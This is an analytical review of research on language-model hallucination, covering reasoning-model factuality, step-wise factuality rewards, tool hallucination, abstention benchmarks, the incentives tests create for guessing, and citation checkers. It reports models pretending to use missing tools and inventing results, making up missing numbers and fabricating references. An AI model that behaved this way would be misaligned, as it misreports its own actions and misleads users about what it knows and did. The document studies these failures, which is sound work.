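Li and Ng compared six reasoning models with six standard counterparts on three tests. TruthfulQA measures whether models repeat common human falsehoods, HalluQA is a similar test in Chinese, and HaluEval-QA asks the model which of two answers is correct. The reasoning models did worse throughout. From DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model from the same Chinese developer, the share of truthful answers fell from 53.0% to 45.2% on TruthfulQA and from 59.1% to 51.1% on HalluQA. Accuracy on HaluEval-QA fell from 70.6% to 51.8%. Li and Ng also read 200 HaluEval-QA responses in which R1 was wrong and V3 was right. Most errors came from a mistaken reasoning step. Less often, the reasoning was correct but the answer contradicted it, or the model reached the right answer and then abandoned it after further reasoning.

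The comparison is hard to interpret. Four of the six reasoning models had no reasoning RL of their own, because DeepSeek made them by training smaller models on R1's written reasoning. Some of their scores are also implausibly low. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.6% on HaluEval-QA, where guessing between two answers should succeed half the time. Many of its responses must have been incomplete or unusable, unless it systematically preferred the wrong option. Li and Ng's results table also contains a counterexample from outside the six pairs. OpenAI's o1 was more truthful than GPT-4o on all three tests, by 3 to 8 percentage points.

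Yao and colleagues grouped reasoning models by training method and compared each with its standard counterpart, usually the model it was trained from. They gave the models no source text and measured accuracy on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, an easier set of 17,944 factual questions.

| Training | Pairs | Change in SimpleQA accuracy (points) | Change in TriviaQA accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, then RL | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
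| RL only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Worked examples only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

The full recipe improved accuracy on both tests in all four pairs. Skipping the worked examples was the most harmful, with one 7-billion-parameter model falling from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. The best and worst recipes both include RL on verifiable answers, so it cannot be harmful in every case. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey that summarizes these results, nevertheless states that "growing evidence suggests reasoning models hallucinate more", which is too broad a claim for what Yao and colleagues found.

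DeepSeek-R1 beat V3 in Yao and colleagues' tests and lost to it in Li and Ng's. Both results can be right, because the first tests measured recall of obscure facts and the second measured resistance to popular misconceptions and planted wrong answers. Accuracy also measures only how often a model is right. On PersonQA, o3's accuracy was 12 percentage points higher than o1's, but it gave twice as many false answers, and R1 could have done something similar. Yao and colleagues' results therefore show better recall, but not necessarily less fabrication.

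To explain the losses, they describe two behaviors, neither of which they found in the standard models they checked. In "flaw repetition", the model rephrases the same mistaken idea again and again, sometimes until it runs out of space. Asked for a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, one model repeated an incorrect quotation and never gave a final answer. In "think-answer mismatch", the final answer differs from the one the reasoning reached. A model decided that Freddie Keppard had founded the jazz band the Red Hot Peppers, which the paper marks as correct, and then answered "Fred Hager". (The founder was in fact Jelly Roll Morton.)

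Among wrong answers on SimpleQA, flaw repetition appeared in 17.8% for a model trained with RL only, 9.7% for one trained only on worked examples, and 5.6% for one trained with both. Think-answer mismatch appeared in 4.6%, 1.0% and 1.0%, respectively. Both behaviors were generally more common in the models trained with only one method, but most wrong answers showed neither. A model that loops without answering makes no false claim, so part of the lost accuracy may not be hallucination.

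Yao and colleagues suggest that the incomplete training recipes also make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times and used the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 0.042 for an RL-only model and by 0.015 and 0.073 for two models trained on worked examples, but shrank by 0.026 under the full recipe. A further test looks for signs of uncertainty inside the models, but its results can't be relied on because nearly every figure in its table is identical to the same model's TriviaQA accuracy, which suggests a copying error.

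The main limitation is that Yao and colleagues tested published models and did not train any themselves. They acknowledge that the models differ in size, training data and length of training as well as in recipe. They did check whether the models that had changed most in training hallucinated most, and found that they did not.

### Rewarding factual steps

If training increases fabrication because it ignores intermediate claims, checking those claims should help. Li and Ng's remedy, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), splits the reasoning into sentences and compares each with supplied evidence, such as Wikipedia passages. A version of HHEM, Vectara's hallucination detection model, is used to score each sentence 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average of these scores to the reward for the final answer. It also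 adjusts the advantage for each sentence, so that training makes contradicted sentences less likely even in a successful attempt and supported sentences more likely even in a failed one.

Li and Ng used FSPO to train small models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on about 8,000 math problems and 2,000 factual questions. With the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the share of truthful answers rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 39.5% to 52.0% on HalluQA. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA and more than doubled to 75.5% on the math benchmark MATH-500. FSPO also did better than ordinary GRPO on the same data, so the factual questions alone do not explain the gain. When the number of factual questions was raised to 8,000, math accuracy fell and the gains on HaluEval-QA were mediocre.

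FSPO works only where a developer has reliable evidence to check each sentence against. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) makes this objection to it and to several later methods, including TruthRL, which assigns different rewards to correct answers, hallucinations and expressions of uncertainty. Li and Ng could not afford to train larger models, so they did not test FSPO on them.

Newer support comes from *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which trained a model that looks up evidence before it answers medical questions. Rewarding only the final answer raised the model's score for correctness by 0.60 but lowered its score for factual support by 0.43. A combined score for five qualities still rose, which hid the decline. Adding a reward for staying faithful to the evidence raised factual support from 2.82 to 4.55 and left correctness almost unchanged. When the researchers replaced the retrieved evidence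 with irrelevant text, accuracy fell by 17 points for the model with the added reward and by only 5 for the model rewarded only for answers. The second model had been retrieving evidence and largely ignoring it. It hallucinated by making unsupported statements, even though its answers were more often correct than before training.

### Inventing tools and their results

The most direct experiment on reasoning training concerns tools. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, built a test from 296 tools, with a request for each that a model can fulfill only by using that tool. They then withheld the tool in two ways:

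- No tool available: the user asks for a named tool, but the model has none.
- Only an irrelevant tool available: the user asks, for example, about the weather, and the model has only a calculator.

In both conditions, the model should tell the user that it cannot do the task. A response counts as a hallucination if the model pretends to use a missing tool, misuses the irrelevant tool or makes up an answer. When asked to look up a restaurant's address with a tool it did not have, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". DeepSeek-R1 graded the responses, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

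They then trained this model with RL on tasks that require tools. In one run the model had to write out its reasoning before acting, and in another it acted directly. Both runs used the same data, reward and settings. They also tried two fixes on the model that reasoned before acting. The task reward measures how well each version uses tools when it has the right ones.

| | Hallucinated, no tool | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool | Task reward |
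|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| RL, acting directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| RL, reasoning first | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Reasoning first, plus an instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning first, plus preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

When the model reasoned first, it did much better at its tasks but was much worse at reporting that a tool was missing. Its scores on two general instruction-following tests fell by less than three points, so the loss was specific to missing tools.

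Yin and colleagues also trained the same model only on GSM8K, a set of math word problems with no tools, and tool hallucinations still rose in both conditions as the model got better at mathematics. The tool-use training could have taught the model always to call a tool, because every task came with the tools it needed and RL never rewarded the model for declining, but training on GSM8K could not have taught it that. This is their most important finding because it shows that the harm can spread to tasks unlike the training.

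The comparison between reasoning first and acting directly is less conclusive. The model that reasoned first also learned far more from its training, reaching a reward of 0.45 against 0.28 for the model that acted directly. Its extra hallucinations could therefore come from learning more about using tools rather than from reasoning itself.

Larger models are affected too. Yin and colleagues compared eight pairs of standard and reasoning models or modes, from 4 billion to a trillion parameters, and in every pair the reasoning version hallucinated more in both conditions. With no tool available, the rate rose from 10.8% for DeepSeek-V3 to 17.6% for R1, and from 1.0% for the standard version of Kimi-K2, the largest model, to 4.4% for its reasoning version. Kimi-K2's increase amounts to about ten responses out of 296, so the consistent direction across pairs is better evidence than any single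 gap. The increases in these larger models were also much smaller than the small model's jump from 35% to 90%.

Instructing the model not to use any tool it had not been given barely helped. Preference training used pairs of responses to teach the model to favor the honest one when a tool was missing and the useful one when the tool was available. This removed more than a third of the hallucinations with no tool available, but the model lost about half of its gain in task reward and still hallucinated more than before RL. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility", but two attempted fixes on one small model cannot establish that. GPT-5 was both more capable than o3 and more honest about broken tools after OpenAI trained it on impossible tasks.

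Yin and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity before and after training on mathematics. On math problems it changed little, with a similarity above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, but on tool requests similarity fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers. They suggest that RL damages the parts of the model that handle tools reliably. Their appendix weakens this explanation. RL on tool tasks raised hallucination to 90% and above, but similarity in the early layers fell only to about 0.87, and it fell about as much for math problems as for tool requests.

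In the abstract they published at the ACL conference in July 2026, Yin and colleagues claim "a causal relationship" between stronger reasoning and tool hallucination, but in another version of the paper they report only that the two are "systematically associated". The controlled runs support a causal claim about RL on this one model, but they don't show that reasoning in general has this effect. Yu and colleagues found no comparison in 58 sources that establishes such a trade-off under matched conditions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) treats the result as a failure to abstain, which would also link it to how models respond to questions that have no answer.

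### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on recent events. Others leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight when the user asks how much prednisone to give it at 5 mg per kilogram. The researchers also made their own by deleting the background from math and science problems. They measured how often models abstained when they should, counting a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out the problem or declined to answer.

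Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the standard models they came from. One was Llama 3.3 70B trained on R1's written reasoning, and the other was s1.1, made from Qwen2.5 32B. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects in which they had learned to reason. s1.1 was more accurate than before on solvable problems, so its training had not failed. When a problem lacked a necessary number, the reasoning models often made one up and used it to produce an answer.

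Neither of these comparisons isolates RL, but Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, whose developers released the model after each stage of training. Training on example responses and on human preferences mostly improved abstention, except when a question lacked context. The final stage, RL on verifiable answers, made abstention worse. This is more direct evidence for the proposed mechanism because it compares the same model before and after RL.

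The models often seemed to notice the problem, since their written reasoning expressed more uncertainty than their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal signs of whether a problem is solvable but do not abstain accordingly. If so, part of the fault lies in how models answer, which may be easier to correct than missing knowledge. A system prompt describing when not to answer increased abstention in both standard and reasoning models, without making them much more likely to refuse answerable questions. The models still did not abstain reliably, and Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the prompt teaches them to reason about uncertainty.

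The grader was a small language model that agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, so small differences are unreliable. A more serious objection is that refusing a trick question and knowing an ordinary fact are different skills. One of the reasoning models, the version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on R1's reasoning, has been tested on both. In Yao and colleagues' tests, it also lost five points of accuracy on SimpleQA, so its problems extended beyond unanswerable questions, but it gained one point on TriviaQA, which asks about easier facts.

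All the models in *AbstentionBench* are now old. *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks a model's statements against a simulated world whose true state is known, includes two newer ones. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% with reasoning off and at each of three reasoning levels. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 7.2% without reasoning and 8.1% at the maximum setting, but on questions about cause and effect it rose from 19.7% to 27.1%. Extra reasoning therefore did little harm overall in these models, though it did more on Claude's answers about cause and effect. Switching reasoning off does not undo a model's training, so these figures cannot show whether the training had already raised the rate.

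## The case that the rate depends on when a model declines to answer

OpenAI's o3 gave more false answers about people than o1 partly because it declined far fewer questions. Measured hallucination rates may also change, then, because models differ in how confident they must be before they answer. Every model lacks some facts, so a new model that answers only when it is nearly certain will have a lower rate than the old one even if it knows no more, while one trained to offer any plausible guess will have a higher rate. On this view, a model's generation and reasoning affect the rate mainly by changing how confident it must be before it answers.

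Kalai and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a model cannot learn some facts from training on text, and that the usual tests then reward it for guessing them.

### Why models get rare facts wrong

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from a huge body of text to assign probabilities to possible statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model will produce errors even if every statement in that text is true.

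The proof compares producing statements with judging them. Imagine a list in which half the statements are true ones drawn from the training distribution and half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can sort the list if a statement counts as true whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues show that

error rate when producing text ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

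Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the cut-off and the total the training distribution assigns to them.

If the model rates an error above the cut-off, it produces that error with a probability higher than the cut-off. If it rates a true statement below the cut-off, it produces that statement too rarely, and when δ is small, most of the missing probability goes to other low-rated statements, where errors far outnumber truths. The factor of 2 appears because each half of the list has half the weight.

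For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates. Pretraining also keeps δ small. If δ were large, the model could fit the text better by scaling the probabilities above the cut-off up or down, and training would already have made that adjustment.

Sorting is hardest when facts follow no pattern. Nothing about a person's name predicts their birthday, so a model that has not seen the date can only guess. Kalai and colleagues estimate how much a model has not seen with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which uses the share of training examples that appear exactly once. They call this share the singleton rate, *sr*. With *N* training examples, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

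error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should therefore get roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The middle terms subtract about two percentage points with 100 million examples but more than 12 with a million, so the bound is of little use for small collections of facts. It is nearly exact for large ones, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate barely exceeds the singleton rate.

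Other errors, such as miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", occur when a model represents a learnable pattern badly. The reasoning model R1 avoids this mistake by spelling the word out. Reasoning can fix that kind of error, but it cannot work out a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

The theory uses an idealized definition of a fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up to that earlier framework, points out that the framework does not define truth beyond the source documents. Under it, a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues separate errors from valid statements directly, but they assume the training text has no errors. They expect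 mistakes in real text to raise error rates.

The theorem also does not make hallucination inevitable in finished products. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database, does arithmetic and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. The bound does not apply to it because it is not calibrated in the sense the theorem requires. Developers can make a model behave more like this program after pretraining, so the theory still needs an explanation for why they have not gone further.

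### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers and customers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing never lowers a score, just as it never lowers the reward in simple reasoning RL. A model that abstains when uncertain will therefore rank below an otherwise identical one that always guesses.

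Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score responses from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an abstention could score below a fair answer containing hallucinations. They argue that adding a few specialized hallucination tests would not help much while the main tests still penalize models for admitting uncertainty. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess either, because guessing is still the better strategy whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

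This part of the argument is less secure than the mathematics. Counting benchmarks shows that an incentive exists, but not how strongly it affects models. To test that directly, Kalai and colleagues would have had to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules, which they did not do.

### When answering pays

Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence the test demands. If a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

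*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is better than declining if this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds *t*.

| Confidence demanded (*t*) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for a guess with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +0.6 |
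| 50% | 1 | +0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

(The paper misprints the penalty at 75% as 2.)

Two models with the same knowledge can have very different hallucination rates if they require different levels of confidence before answering. Suppose each model has 96% confidence in its answers to 50 questions and 20% confidence in its answers to another 50, and these levels match how often it is right. One model answers everything and gets 58 right and 42 wrong. The other answers only when its confidence is at least 50%, so it gets 48 right and 2 wrong and abstains on 50. As a share of the questions each model didn't answer correctly, the first model's hallucination rate is 100% (42 of 42) and the second's is about 4% (2 of 52).

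Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated because a model otherwise has no basis for setting how often to decline. If the penalty is unstated, a model that declines often scores best on some tests, and one that rarely declines scores best on others. Stating it could allow a single model to score best on all of them by adjusting how readily it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this adjustment behavioral calibration, and testers could check for it by asking the same questions at several thresholds.

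### How AA-Omniscience measures guessing

AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, applies part of this advice. When it launched in November 2025, it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues had GPT-5 write the questions from authoritative sources and filter out ambiguous or easy ones. They acknowledge that using GPT-5 might favor models in its family. The models being tested answer from memory, without tools.

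One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of answers in these four categories, then

hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*)

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

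The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so a model maximizes its score by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident. However, the prompt includes only the instruction that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, with no mention of this penalty. One model might take that to require 50% confidence and another 90%. Differences in the results therefore partly reflect how models interpret a vague instruction.

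The launch results fit the threshold view well. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly and had the best index, 4.8, because it guessed less. Larger open models were more accurate than smaller ones but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. In its launch post, Artificial Analysis (2025) likewise attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates. It attributed the strong results of OpenAI and xAI, the maker of Grok, to accuracy.

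The hallucination rate is a poor measure of progress by itself because it can rise when a model learns more. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong and abstains on 40. Its rate is 10 out of the 50 questions it did not get right, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions on which it abstained, its rate rises to 10 out of 30, or 33%, although it has made no new errors. A model that knows very little can also have a low rate. On the September 2026 leaderboard kept by Jackson and colleagues, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

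### Late 2026: similar knowledge, very different rates

Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1 in October 2026. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. It also changed the grading model, and it warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

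The table gives results for three leading models on version 1.1. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which lists an accuracy of 79% and an index, now called the net score, of 67. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. For the other entries, that share is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions not answered correctly.

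| Version 1.1, late 2026 | Right | Wrong (calculated) | Abstained or partly right (calculated) | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 65.5% | 17.4% | 17.1% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 58.3% | 4.8% | 36.9% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 48.9% | 2.1% | 49.0% | 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% |

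Opus 5.5 was right 7 percentage points more often than Carbon at high effort, but it was also wrong more than three times as often. A difference in knowledge cannot explain the extra wrong answers, because Opus 5.5 also gave more right ones. It answered about 20% more of the questions, and most of its additional answers were wrong.

When Carbon's reasoning effort was raised from medium to high, its hallucination rate nearly tripled, from 4.2% to 11.4%, while its accuracy rose from 48.9% to 58.3%. As a share of all questions, right answers rose by 9.4 percentage points and wrong answers by 2.6, so in effect the additional answers were right 78% of the time. They would raise the model's score at a penalty of 1 or 3 per wrong answer and lower it at a penalty of 9. Whether the higher setting is better therefore depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

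Reasoning does not consistently move the threshold in one direction in other models. In version 1 results that Jackson and colleagues published in March 2026, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61% at medium effort to 80% at its highest setting. But switching reasoning on lowered Claude Opus 4.5's rate from 75% to 60% and raised its accuracy from 41% to 46%.

### Is there a trend across generations?

Version 1 ran for almost a year and covered several generations of models. The table below lists each company's models in order, at high or maximum effort where a setting is given. Most figures come from the March 2026 leaderboard. The Claude 4.1 Opus figures date from the launch, and GPT-5's differ slightly from its launch results. The figures for GPT-5.5 and the rate for Opus 4.7 come from an April 23 post by Artificial Analysis (2026). Figures marked "about" are calculated from index scores, including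 the 26 that Jackson and colleagues list for Opus 4.7 and the August scores that Artificial Analysis gives for Opus 5 and Fable 5.

| Version 1 | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| o1 | 35% | 69% | 45% |
| o3 | 38% | 87% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 41% | 82% | 49% |
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 51% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | 80% | 45% |
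| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 60% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 61% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 46% | 36% | about 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | about 62% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | about 63% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | about 73% | 24% |
| **Google** | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 87% | 53% |
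| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 91% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 22% |

The hallucination rate shows no steady trend at OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's fell by 31 percentage points with GPT-5.1 and rose by 29 with GPT-5.2. Anthropic's fell sharply with Opus 4.7 and then rose above its earlier level. Google's barely changed from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro and then almost halved. Swings this large between consecutive releases look more like changes in when a model answers than like gradual improvement.

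Accuracy rose at all three companies, with only small reversals. Wrong answers as a share of all questions fell unevenly, from about half for o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to less than a quarter for the best models of 2026. GPT-6 Astra continued this decline. Its index of 44 in September, at high effort, was the best on version 1. Its accuracy cannot have been above about 65%, because Claude models held the top three places for accuracy. It therefore answered at most about 22% of all questions wrongly, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5, and its hallucination rate was at most about 64%.

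Opus 5 shows why the choice of denominator matters for the trend. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the model tends to answer more often when uncertain, and gives its hallucination rate as 50%. Artificial Analysis's August figures imply a rate closer to 62%. Both are much higher than Opus 4.7's 36%. Yet in the August figures, the share of answers that were wrong stayed close to 30%, while the share of questions that got a definite answer rose from 65% with Opus 4.7 to about 85% with Opus 5. An answer from Opus 5 was therefore about as reliable as one from Opus 4.7, but across all the questions Opus 5 gave more right answers and somewhat more wrong ones.

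Version 1.1 covers too few generations to establish a trend. Google's newest models have the lowest rates among the leading models, with Gemini 4 Argon also at 4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was at 59% in November. Google's fall from Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% is probably too large to come only from the new questions, because removing questions that a model already answers correctly doesn't change its hallucination rate.

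### What better knowledge adds

Measured rates do not reflect only a threshold for answering, because wrong answers can fall without more abstention. From Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points and wrong answers fell from 53% to 40% of all questions, even though the newer model left fewer questions without a definite answer. From Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro, accuracy was almost unchanged and wrong answers fell from 40% to 22% as the model abstained more. Of the total decline of 31 percentage points, about 13 came with greater knowledge and 18 with more abstention.

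The results for Claude Fable 5.2 support the same objection to rankings by hallucination rate. Its rate is probably higher than that of Opus 5.5, but it gives wrong answers to only about 12% of all questions, against 17%, because it answers many more correctly. The questions it can't answer correctly are few and very hard, and guessing on most of them produces fewer wrong answers than guessing on half of a larger set.

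Even Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement required more than a higher confidence threshold for answering. Gemini 3 Pro's definite answers were right about 58% of the time. If its successor had withheld 18 percentage points of those answers at random, it would have lost nearly 11 points of accuracy, but it lost less than one. It must have distinguished likely errors from likely successes well, or learned enough new facts to replace the right answers it withheld. A threshold is useful only if a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, which training can also improve. Raising the threshold also doesn't prevent errors that the model is confident about.

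### What abstaining costs

When AA-Omniscience launched, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth out of 36, ahead of GPT-5, despite being useless. Jackson and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer, which would lower the confidence needed to justify an answer from 50% to a third. The model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

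The same penalty determines whether Carbon, which declines more often, is better than Opus 5.5. At high effort, Carbon gives 7.2 percentage points fewer right answers than Opus 5.5 and 12.6 points fewer wrong ones. Opus 5.5 is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than 0.57 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That might hold for someone collecting ideas to check later, but hardly for someone looking up a drug dose. Fable 5.2 beats Carbon at high effort unless a wrong answer does nearly three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

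The firm has also given abstention some weight in its main ranking of models, the kind of change Kalai and colleagues asked for. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of that ranking, and avoiding hallucination counts for 5%. Developers now lose some credit by letting a model guess, although other tests still make up most of the ranking.

Abstaining is much less of a drawback when the model can look up the answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the launch questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of just 26%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such models may suit systems with external tools, because a model that can detect when it lacks an answer can pass the question to a search engine instead of guessing.

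## The case that checks outside the model remove fabricated citations

It is usually easy to check whether an article about a treatment exists, even though it can be hard to establish whether the treatment works. Publishers register their articles in public databases, which a program can search in about a second. Supporters of harnesses therefore argue that developers don't have to make a model knowledgeable or cautious about references, because the harness can look up every reference and remove those that don't exist.

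*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 model-written citations against three databases, at a median of 1.2 seconds each, and found matches for 40,529. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a guide for teachers who mark computing dissertations, recommends doing the same lookup by hand. According to the guide, this step alone catches most completely invented references.

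### From a reference to a database record

A checker first has to find the references in a text and split each one into fields. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, describe a simple version that uses fixed rules and no language model. It extracts the title, authors, venue, year and DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication. If there is a DOI, the checker looks it up in Crossref, where publishers register them. It also searches for the title in Crossref and in Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and takes up to five candidates from each. It then scores how well each candidate matches the reference:

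score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

Each component runs from 0 to 1, and a year that is off by one gets half credit. A reference is classed as "exists" if its best candidate scores at least 0.85, "fabricated" if the best score is below 0.60 or the search finds nothing, and "unresolved" if the best score falls in between.

Suppose a model cites *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, but dates it to 2024 and gets no credit for the venue. The reference scores 0.60 for the title, 0.20 for the authors and 0.075 for the year, and its total of 0.875 is enough to pass. If the year and venue are right but all the authors are invented, it scores 0.80 and stays unresolved. If the checker counts the share of surnames that match, getting one of four right would raise that to 0.85, which passes. The cut-offs therefore determine how much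 of a reference can be wrong before the checker rejects it.

Zhao and colleagues ran this checker on 17,443 references from four now-old models without search. At most 47.5% of a model's references passed. In nearly every test, the checker left between 36% and 61% unresolved. The researchers checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and four were real, so a harness can't safely keep or delete all unresolved references.

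A reference can also be missing from a database because the database is incomplete. Crossref covers over 140 million works but may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) presents a free tool that searches Crossref first. If the best match is poor or some details disagree, the tool also queries Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, an open index that combines several sources, and compares their lists of authors. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) sends references that OpenAlex doesn't fully confirm to a language model with web search. *RefVerifier* (2026) labels works such as unpublished manuscripts "unvalidatable" instead of treating them as suspicious.

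The harness can then keep the reference, repair it, delete it or send it back to the model. CheckIfExist repairs references by exporting the database's record instead of what the user entered. This works well for a misspelled name. It is riskier for an invented reference that blends parts of several real papers, because the closest record may be a paper that the writer never consulted and that may have nothing to do with the claim.

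### CiteAudit's pipeline

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, built a more elaborate checker for the references in finished papers. A planning model sends each reference through up to four stages:

1. A model that can read page images extracts the references from the PDF and splits them into fields.
2. A memory component compares the reference with those the system has already verified and accepts it if the similarity is above 0.92.
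3. A search component retrieves pages through Google, and a judge model decides whether any of them confirms the reference.
4. If none does, a crawler looks in Google Scholar, publishers' pages, DOI records and preprint servers, and the judge decides again. If there is still no match, the system flags the reference as fake.

The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, may use only the retrieved pages. For academic works, every word of the title must match. Author lists may be shortened or use initials. The year can differ by up to two because many papers first appear as preprints. The judge must also disregard a page where the reference appears only in an unrelated paper's bibliography. Otherwise, an invented reference could pass if one published paper had copied it.

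Shi and colleagues tested the system on two sets of references. They made the fakes in the first set by altering real references and collected the fakes in the second from papers and preprints. GPTZero, in the last row, is a commercial detector.

| | Altered set: fakes caught (of 2,500) | Altered set: real references rejected (of 3,586) | Collected set: fakes caught (of 467) | Collected set: real references rejected (of 2,889) |
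|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's pipeline | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |

The pipeline was the only one of the four to do well on both sets. It took about 11 seconds per ten references, compared with nearly 50 for GPT-5.2. When Shi and colleagues looked into why strong models did poorly, they found that the models did not reliably search even when told to. A harness avoids this problem by running the search itself.

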